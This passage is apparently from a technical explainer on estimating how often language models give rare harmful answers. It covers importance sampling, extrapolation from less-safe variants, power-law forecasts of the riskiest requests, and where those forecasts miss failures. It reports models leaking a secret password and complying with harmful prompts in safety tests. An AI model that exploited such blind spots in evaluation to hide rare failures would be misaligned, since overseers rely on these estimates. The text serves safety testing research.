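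Reichherzer and colleagues found errors of this kind in the longer coding tasks. For two models, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the failures they sampled for ALE. Reweighting those samples gave an estimate 77 times too low for one model and 11 times too high for the other, while ALE's line was off by less than a factor of 1.5 for both. In the tasks where the samples contained at least 90% of the tested model's failures, reweighting was more accurate, and the line overestimated one rate fivefold.

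Extrapolation can miss failures too. If the less safe models rarely give answer B, the measured trend describes answer A, so extending it predicts only how often the tested model gives answer A. For the rarest failure in the coding tasks, ALE's estimate was about eight times too low.

Testers may get no warning, because the sampled failures can all have similar weights while a failure they didn't sample accounts for most of the true rate. Yang and colleagues stress that testers can't prove from the observed weights that the sampling model has covered every important form of an event. Reichherzer and colleagues compute a reweighted estimate from the same batch as a cross-check on the line. A large gap between the two is suspicious, but both could miss the same failure. Testers could also repeat the estimate with several variants, and check whether any known failures of the tested model resemble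 the ones they sampled.

The problem matters particularly for recovery because a less safe variant may agree to harmful requests at once, while a safety-trained model's rare harmful answers might begin with a warning or a partial refusal. An estimate based on the variant's openings could then miss most of the tested model's own harmful starts.

### Forecasting across many requests

So far, the request has been fixed and only the model's choice of tokens has been random. In ordinary use, requests also vary, and some are much riskier than others.

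Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a language model output a particular token. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers that always chose the most probable next token, so only the input varied. They established the true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about four billion inputs. They limited each estimation method they tested to about 65,000 runs of the model.

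Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the token, gave the best estimates, but it fails if the search finds no such inputs. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolating it to more extreme values. This was less accurate, but it can give an estimate without any examples of the failure.

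Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how bad the riskiest request will be when a model receives far more requests than its testers tried. Each request has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They found that it approximately follows a *power law*:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

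So every tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose the factor is one-half, and the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 100 million responses. The riskiest of 1,000 would then do so once in 10,000 responses, the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. A model could therefore look very safe in a small test and still fail regularly on some request after release.

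Jones and colleagues make a forecast by fitting a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, on a scale where the power law becomes straight. They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Estimating each request's true risk by sampling would have taken a lot of computation, so most of these forecasts used substitutes. One was the probability of a single fixed harmful text, which ignores every other way of giving the same help. Another was the probability of a key word in that text, given the words before it. This is similar to a prefix test lasting one token, because it assumes the harmful answer has already begun. Forecasts based on it measure how readily the model continues a harmful answer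 without accounting for how rarely it starts one.

Angell and colleagues replaced these substitutes with their own estimates of each request's violation rate. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. This was an easier test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and both contained rewordings of the same original requests.

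*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses when these forecasts go wrong. Chance variation among the riskiest test requests usually makes the forecast too high, because the standard way of plotting them makes the fitted line slightly too steep. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test includes no requests of a rare and dangerous kind, the forecast tends to be too low.

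Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred. The model's responses to other prompts may give no sign that these exist.

They then forecast the probability that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for a small Qwen model was about 60 times too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and these occurred on natural prompts in a test that wasn't designed to produce them.

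Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest responses become easier to forecast. In a test where models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so the researchers checked longer replies as well. Before this training, a four-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies. In 170 of those (44%), the leak came only after the first token, so the score missed it. The trained model never leaked the password, so in this case the training prevented the later leaks too.

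### Separating rare starts from good recovery

The most precise checks use small models and events such as a chosen word appearing in the output. The estimates for harmful chat answers come from open models that answer a single message without a chain of thought. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their method to reasoning models and to longer conversations, where a second model would have to play the user, but they haven't tested either. For agents that take dozens of actions, the weights would have to cover many more tokens.

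Extrapolation estimates only the overall violation rate, and even a perfect estimate of that rate would leave the start rate and the continuation rate unknown.

Importance sampling with a switch could separate the two. Let $w$ be the weight of an opening, and let $b$ be 1 if a judge finds that the opening has begun to comply and 0 if not. For harmful answers that begin within the first $t$ tokens, the start rate and the continuation rate are

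$$s = \mathbb{E}_q[w\,b] \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w\,b\,g]}{\mathbb{E}_q[w\,b]}$$

In the example with eager and hesitant openings, this gives a start rate of about one in 10,000 and a continuation rate of 21%. Angell and colleagues report only the total, but testers could get both rates from the same kind of sample by having a judge read the openings as well as the complete responses.

The continuation rate would apply to the tested model's own harmful starts, which borrowed prefixes and clean ordinary samples can't provide. In that example, a thousand samples from the variant would include about 100 hesitant openings, as many as a million ordinary responses would. That is enough to estimate the continuation rate to within about eight percentage points.
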